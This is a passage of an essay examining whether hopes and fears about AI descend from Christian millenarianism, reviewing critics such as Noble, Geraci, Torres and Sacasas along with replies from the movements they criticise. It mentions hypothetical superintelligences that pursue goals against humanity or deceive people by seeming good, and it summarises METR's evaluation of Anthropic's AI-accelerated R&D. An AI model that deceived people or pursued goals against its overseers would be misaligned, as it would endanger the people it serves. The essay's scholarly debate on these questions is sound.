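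Another contributor, the legal scholar Anna Su, is more interested in what theology could teach AI researchers. *Religion, the constitutional tradition, and AI alignment* (Su 2026) begins with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that must make as many paper clips as possible and starts converting people into them. She sees in it the old theological problem of how to bind a powerful being so that it reliably does good. She cites Noble for the Christian roots of technology, but she misdates his book to 1993 and says that he was not talking about AI, although the book has a chapter on it.

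Su takes up Noble's warning, which the other critics pass over, that millenarian movements tend to bypass institutions and their procedures because they see institutions as part of the fallen present. She takes a related idea from Erik Davis, who wrote *TechGnosis*, that a gnostic strand in tech culture leaves the authority to interpret with the technically initiated. Scott and Klassen describe her remedy as a new constitutionalism, aimed at machines instead of kings. Someone could want public rules for the companies that build AI whether they think the paper-clip story is nonsense or a real danger.

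Su is less convincing when she argues that AI researchers speak the language of eschatology. She quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI safety, who in 2023 called for a global halt to AI development and predicted that otherwise "we are all going to die". She says that extinction and radical flourishing are the stakes of theology, but extinction is also at stake in research on asteroid impacts, and a forecast doesn't become theological because it concerns everyone. Su also heard a workshop speaker describe the ideal superintelligence as a bodhisattva, but a Buddhist figure is awkward evidence for a Christian genealogy. And Yudkowsky's demand for a halt is hard to reconcile with Gorcenski's view that talk of extinction does the industry no harm.

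### TESCREAL and "secular religion"

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace AI's ideologies to a different source, eugenics. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that they think drives the race to build AGI. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early, optimistic form of transhumanism, and cosmism is close to it. Singularitarians expect the Singularity, and rationalists belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" that contains a "clash of eschatologies", and compares its internal quarrels to a family dispute. Members of these groups reply that the label is too broad or slanted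 to be useful, and Ozy Brennan criticises it in Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*.

Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, shares the critics' suspicion of Silicon Valley but not their use of the word "religion". In her contribution to the Immanent Frame forum, *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), she observes that Gebru and Torres support their genealogy with institutional and biographical links between eugenicists and present-day AI circles. She replies that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century and that statistics developed alongside it, so a connection with eugenics is too common to discredit one field in particular.

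Van Geuns also notes that Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wanted it to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". Galton was recommending a secular religion, whereas Torres uses the phrase "secular religion" to accuse AI enthusiasts of only pretending to be secular. Van Geuns prefers to use it to identify where people have placed their hopes for a better future. She connects Torres's accusation with Torres's path from an evangelical childhood through New Atheism to AI futurism and out again. But Torres's biography is a poor guide to whether the accusation is right, just as Kurzweil's is a poor guide to whether uploading will work.

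### The stages of a prophecy

Ruby Thelot makes the most systematic attempt to fit both fears and hopes about AI to a religious pattern. Thelot divides millenarian prophecy into six stages: the world is soiled, a prophet gives warning, a time of trials follows, humanity's survival comes into question, a higher power intervenes, and a perfect age begins. In the AI version, human bodies and minds are defective, and AI is supposed to free people from them. The trials are mass unemployment. A superintelligence that doesn't share human values then threatens to wipe out humanity, until researchers solve the alignment problem and bring about an age of plenty. Thelot casts the superintelligence as the Antichrist because both deceive people by seeming good.

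Thelot makes existential risk the fourth step on the way to paradise, which allows him to treat the fear and the hope as parts of one story. But that story combines the views of two opposed camps. The optimists supply the prophecy and the utopia, while the pessimists expect a superintelligence to "destroy us all", with no paradise afterwards. Thelot also writes that in both the Christian and the AI narratives the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise to arrive. That may be true of Revelation, but people who work on alignment think they might prevent the catastrophe, or they would have little reason to work on it.

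Some people do hold both the hope and the fear. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, Farrell (2025) reports that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. He therefore expects, or at least wants, something like the transformed beings in Geraci's four-part pattern. But his warning doesn't depend on that wish, because someone content with a normal lifespan still has good reason to fear a machine that would cut it short.

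Thelot argues that only those who could pay would be saved by uploading or leaving the planet. Like Ali, Thelot notes that the leading visionaries are overwhelmingly Western and male. Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events, and concludes that because warnings about AI resemble old prophecies, they are less relevant to policy than to the study of "repressed ancient anxieties".

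In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Sam Kahn (2026) similarly dismisses Elon Musk's optimistic prediction that money won't matter in 2036. He calls it a religious vision rather than an economic prediction because, he says, nothing in particular suggests AI will abolish money by then. If he is right, the prediction fails as economics, and calling it religious can at most help explain why Musk made it.

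The sociologist Stef Aupers found another source for the fear of AI without drawing on Noble. In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past*, he describes four months of fieldwork in Silicon Valley about 25 years ago, including some 40 interviews. One programmer told him that everybody who wanted to become a god would become one. But people who wrote software for Apple, Microsoft and Atari told him that complex programs were unpredictable and felt alive. A software designer expected people to bargain with artificial intelligences as their ancestors had bargained with spirits.

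Aupers explains this with the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's theory that magic arises where people feel powerless before something they can neither understand nor control. On that account, programmers could come to fear AI through working with computers, without any influence from Joachim. Aupers admits that the evidence is anecdotal, but he did at least ask programmers what they felt.

### A Christian heresy

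Religious outlets welcomed Samuel's essay. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) relayed her argument about medieval Catholicism and technology, and Preaching Today offered her summary to preachers. But a Christian who objects to AI enthusiasm has to argue that it is the wrong religion, not merely that it is religious.

L. M. Sacasas, who wrote the blog The Frailest Thing, makes that complaint in a newsletter essay that shares Geraci's title, *Apocalyptic AI*. He classes the religion of technology as a Christian heresy. It keeps the hope of surviving death but abandons the teachings that human nature is given, that what is wrong with people is partly moral, that God saves them by grace, and that the body will rise. He also tries out a milder description, "fan-fiction", in which human ingenuity fulfils Christian hopes without God's help. In his account, the Enlightenment renamed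 Providence, heaven and grace as progress, utopia and technology.

The word "heresy" fits Moravec better than it fits the medieval figures in Noble's history. Hugh of St Victor was a respected theologian, and the monks who built watermills lived under Church rules. Noble found that the religion of technology grew within Western Christianity, so a Christian who uses his history also faces an awkward question about the Church's part in it.

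Sacasas explains the fear of AI, which Noble did not. He argues that modern thinkers pictured the human being as a bodiless mind with rational control over the material world. The people most attached to that picture now worry that a bodiless mind of their own making will overthrow them while pursuing its own goals. He concludes that the danger is ultimately modern technology's long tendency to push the human person aside, rather than a new and alien superintelligence. He calls AI apocalyptic only in the original Greek sense of the word, because it reveals that the modern world is ending.

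He also quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked AI researchers why they continued work they thought might end in calamity. Many answered that they felt responsible for bringing a new form of intelligence into the world. Klein was giving his impression of many conversations, not survey results, but the answer resembles the hope for a successor species that Noble described.

Sacasas may have explained why people imagine the dangerous machine as pure intellect, but he has more difficulty explaining why they fear it. If attachment to the bodiless mind produced the fear, the researchers in Noble's AI chapter should have been among the most frightened. Yet Danny Hillis, in a passage Sacasas quotes from that chapter, said he was not "overly perturbed" that something better might replace us, and Moravec called the replacements our children.

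## Does a religious origin explain or discredit beliefs about AI?

Sacasas builds on Noble's history but also points out a weakness in it. In an essay on Christianity and technology for The Frailest Thing, he writes that Noble "has not drawn very precise causal relationships" and instead cites as many plausible instances as he can. That is a problem for anyone who wants to explain today's beliefs about AI by their religious past, because such an explanation requires religion to be a cause of those beliefs.

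### Whether religion drove technology or justified it

Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies at the University of Dayton, suspects that Noble has the order backwards. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, he argues that people wanted better tools anyway and, in a Christian society, defended them with Christian reasons because their neighbours might otherwise have suspected them of worldliness or even magic. He notes that the horse collar, new techniques of glass-making and the spread of windmills all came before Joachim of Fiore. He thinks Noble's evidence shows only that people justify technology in religious terms in religious times but not in less religious ones.

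Barnes's objection about dates is weaker than he supposes. He treats Joachim as Noble's first major case, but Noble began with Erigena, some three centuries earlier. A religious justification could also have an effect even if it wasn't the inventor's original motive, because a good theological defence helped a project go ahead if a suspicious bishop could stop it. Barnes's other objection is harder to answer. Noble never says what proportion of engineers, astronauts or biologists connected their work with their religion, and quotations from famous people can't establish it. Barnes wants this figure for the people who proposed and funded the projects as well as those who carried them out.

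Before Noble wrote, historians of the Middle Ages had already argued about whether Christianity drove European technology. Lynn White held that Latin Christianity made Europeans eager to use machines. His evidence included a ninth-century psalter that shows the ungodly sharpening a sword on a whetstone while the godly use a grindstone turned by a crank, the first crank recorded outside China. Jacques Le Goff replied in 1980 that theologians changed their view of labour only after the economy had changed. In a 1987 book, George Ovitt examined medieval commentaries on the six days of creation and found more about stewardship of nature than about exploiting it. He also found that the Benedictines valued work for its effect on the monk's soul, and that they gave it to lay brothers or hired labourers when they could. Ovitt thought the Church had helped technology mainly by not interfering, which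 let craftsmen judge a tool by what it produced.

Noble borrowed from both White and Ovitt, and Sacasas complains that Noble gave no sign that the two disagree. Ovitt's account is a problem for Noble because monks who gave up manual work when they had the chance probably didn't see better machinery as their means of salvation.

Spaceflight allows a better test, because the people involved left private papers. The historian Kendrick Oliver read diaries and letters in NASA's archives for his book *To Touch the Face of God*. In a passage quoted in Patheos' *The Religious History of the Space Race*, he concludes that religious faith "was rarely an inspiration for the project of spaceflight" and mattered mostly as "a source of validation". Many NASA staff went to church, and their families relied on it for company and support. But the staff's faith seemed to have little to do with why they chose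 the job or how they did it. Weitekamp (2013), reviewing the book, adds that Oliver described the agency's own position as "operational agnosticism". NASA became even more nervous about religion after the atheist Madalyn O'Hair sued over the Apollo 8 reading from Genesis.

Spaceflight was Noble's best-documented modern case, so Oliver's finding counts heavily against him, though it isn't quite conclusive. Oliver warns that people in 1950s America might have professed their faith publicly only out of prudence. Silence is just as hard to interpret, since many Protestants thought it proper to keep their faith out of the office.

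A comparable study of AI would examine the letters and grant applications of people like Minsky and Moravec to see whether they hoped to escape death before they chose their research problems, or added that hope later for a popular audience. It would also have to include researchers who never wrote a popular book. The hope may have had little influence on many of them, since many people Geraci interviewed at Carnegie Mellon said that Moravec's ideas had never come up in conversation.

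Some historians doubt that "drove or justified" is a good way to frame the question. Jennifer Karns Alexander introduced a special issue of the journal *History and Technology* on religion in 2020. A respondent read her as blaming the field's troubles on poor terminology and a habit of ranking technological knowledge above religious knowledge. The respondent thought the deeper problem was that historians of technology work from a secularised picture of the world, while a believer's picture includes the sacred. This argument has some merit for the ninth century, when a monk might not have seen his work and his worship as two things, one of which could cause the other. It helps Noble much less with professed atheists in a computer science department, who do separate the two.

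### Whether the pattern fits fears as well as hopes

The best case for including fears comes from the sociologist James Hughes, who sympathises with transhumanism. In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (2008), he defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one, and that a redeemer will cast down the evil and raise up the righteous. This definition covers both apocalypticism and millenarianism. He finds the same impulse in revolutionary socialism and fascism, so a movement can be millennialist without believing in a god.

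By that standard, Hughes could class Yudkowsky's research institute as messianic. A small, almost monastic group hoped to build a friendly superintelligence that would protect humanity from hostile ones, a plan that included a catastrophe, a redeemer and a better world. Hughes also finds something like damnation, which Geraci's four-part pattern leaves out, in Moravec's work. Moravec wrote that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and that this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth.

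Yudkowsky's later demand for a global halt fits the description much less well, because it has no redeemer. Other recent warnings don't fit well either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. If it happens as quickly as he fears, he expects it to kill everyone. But he lists ways he could be wrong: the AI companies could stop, others could stop them, the estimates could be mistaken, progress could hit a bottleneck, or it could all go well anyway. 4 Ezra could not include such a list, because in it God has already settled what will happen. Geraci noticed that Kurzweil's exponential law similarly settles the outcome in the hopeful version.

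Mowshowitz does share one conviction with the old apocalypses, that time is short. A warning can also be religious even if people can avert the disaster. Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days, they repent, and God spares it. But Jonah's warning isn't apocalyptic in Geraci's sense, because the people of Nineveh keep the city they have and don't receive a new world or imperishable bodies. A halt to AI development would likewise leave people with the world and the bodies they have now.

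Some evidence suggests that the difference affects how people behave. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. They asked people how soon the world would end, whether humans or divine forces would cause it, how much influence they personally had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Of the 1,409 people in the American national sample, nearly a third expected the end within their lifetime. People who thought the end was near and caused by humans saw greater dangers and supported more extreme action to prevent them. Those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention.

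The study also gives the critics some support. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* reports validating one measure across Catholics, two kinds of Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the nonreligious, so secular and religious expectations of the end are alike enough to compare on the same scale. But the two kinds of belief are associated with opposite attitudes to prevention. The respondents were members of the public, not AI researchers, and a correlation doesn't show that the beliefs produced the attitudes. Even so, someone who fears extinction by AI probably won't think like someone waiting for the Last Day.

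A more direct test would be to ask people who warn about AI whether they would accept a world where nobody ever builds superintelligence and people still die at around eighty. Someone who needs superintelligence for salvation should refuse. Yudkowsky hopes for immortality, but he has called for an indefinite halt to its development.

### Whether ancestry bears on truth

Even if the critics are right about both the history and the pattern, that wouldn't show that the beliefs are false. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves. Thelot comes close to the fallacy when he treats the resemblance between AI warnings and failed prophecies as a reason to keep the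 warnings out of policy.

A debunking argument is more careful. Its first premise is about causes, for example that people expect superhuman machines because they grew up in a culture full of Christian hopes. Its second is that those hopes would have produced the expectation whether or not such machines were coming. If both are true, the fact that these people expect the machines is no evidence that the machines are coming, and anyone who had treated it as evidence should become less confident. The argument is not meant to show that the machines aren't coming.

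As a made-up example, suppose a listener gives a claim about AI a 10 percent chance of being true, then hears that a group of researchers endorse it. Suppose also that the researchers would endorse it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true, and the researchers endorse 90 of those and 270 of the 900 false ones. So 90 of the 360 claims they endorse are true, and the listener should raise the estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent.

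Suppose a critic shows that the researchers would endorse a claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true. They then endorse 90 true claims and 810 false ones, and the listener's estimate returns to 10 percent. If religious hopes raise the probability of endorsing a false claim only from 0.3 to 0.6, the estimate is about 14 percent. The estimate doesn't fall below 10 percent in any of these cases, because that would require the researchers to be more likely to endorse false claims than true ones.

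Evidence that doesn't depend on the researchers' word counts as much as before. If the listener learns of a measurement that is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds double whether or not the listener still trusts the testimony. Someone at 25 percent moves to 40 percent, and someone the critic has persuaded to return to 10 percent moves to about 18 percent.

The debunker's case is strongest with people who can't check such measurements, which is most people, because they have little except testimony to rely on. Its weakest step is the first, which requires religion to have produced the belief and not just the vocabulary. If Barnes is right that people use religious language to defend what they already wanted, a critic can find any amount of religious imagery in the AI literature without undermining anyone's reasons for believing it.

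Many people are sure that no machine could ever think, and that conviction also has religious origins, among them Descartes's view of the mind as a gift from heaven. Anyone who discounts Moravec's beliefs because of his culture has to discount those of some of his opponents for the same reason.

The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is a good example of evidence that doesn't rest on enthusiasm. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending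 on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

A critic could fairly apply the debunking argument to the interviews and surveys, since people who work at an AI company may overrate what AI does for them, but not to the performance data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, however, so the public has to take the evaluators' word for that evidence. A critic could then fairly ask whether the evaluators would have reported danger whatever they saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, suggests that they would not have. In it, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, though they thought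 it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

These findings concern only the step in the argument for a coming superintelligence where AI speeds up its own development. They do not support claims about mind uploading or resurrecting the dead by simulation, which still rest much more on believers' confidence.

### Replies from the people criticised

Most direct replies to Noble have come from reviewers and historians. People in the movements the critics describe have generally answered the broader charge that their movements are religions.

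Brennan's article in Asterisk is a reply to Torres and mentions neither Noble nor Geraci. Brennan grants that the acronym TESCREAL describes a real set of shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice how much they agree on. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

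Brennan responds to the charge of "secular religion" by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in it. That is fair, but he is responding more to the insult than to the argument. Torres also said that the promised paradise could excuse almost anything done to reach it. Brennan replies that the movement's large funders support both present and future people, and that those who fear AI expect it within decades, so they aren't staking everything on a tiny chance of a vast reward.

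Brennan is less consistent about what Torres and the longtermists disagree on. At one point she says the disagreement is "about factual matters", chiefly whether AI might drive humanity extinct in the next 30 years. Near the end she says it is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". If the dispute is factual, comparisons with religion are irrelevant and people should look at the evidence. The critics have some reason to talk about rival visions of paradise if it is about utopia. The factual account seems closer to the truth for AI risk, since people who want quite different utopias can all want to avoid being killed by AI.

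Hughes accepts the comparison with millennialism and tries to use it. He thinks that millennial habits of thought lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic about them, and that knowing this helps to separate well-grounded assessments from the cultural assumptions around them. This seems the most useful way to apply the history, because it shows people where to look for mistakes without prejudging what they will find. When he returned to the subject in 2012, he listed Geraci's 2008 article among his references but didn't argue with it, and he didn't mention Noble. He agreed that Enlightenment thinkers had taken over older hopes of a perfect society and a longer life and proposed to fulfil them through science.

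He also cited a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, in which more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment and not from divine intervention. Noble held that the religious compulsion is largely unconscious, so this result would not have persuaded him, and his thesis is very hard to test by asking people. The survey is a bigger problem for Geraci, who drew conclusions about transhumanism as a whole from its most apocalyptic strand, because only a minority of the members expected the Singularity by 2050.

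The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known complaint about the word "religion". In Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015), he recalls reading that transhumanism is a religion, along with environmentalism, capitalism, Apple and Unix, and tries to think of something that isn't. Medicine, he jokes, has white-robed priests and an annual ritual, the check-up, and even not stepping in front of buses has a commandment, holy places (crosswalks) and terrible vengeance on sinners. He names neither Noble nor Geraci. His joke is an effective objection to Samuel's list of effective altruism's prophets, texts and holidays, and to a definition as wide as Geraci's. It doesn't apply to Noble, who had said that he wasn't drawing that kind of analogy.

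Alexander admits that some movements seem more religious than others, because people build their friendships, their taste in art and their whole outlook around them, but he would rather call these communities or cultures. He says members of such a group take evidence against the shared beliefs as an attack on who they are. This gives a debunker a better starting point than Joachim of Fiore does. If AI researchers would lose their friends by changing their minds, they are likely to keep endorsing the group's claims whether or not those claims are true, and a critic could check this by interviewing them.
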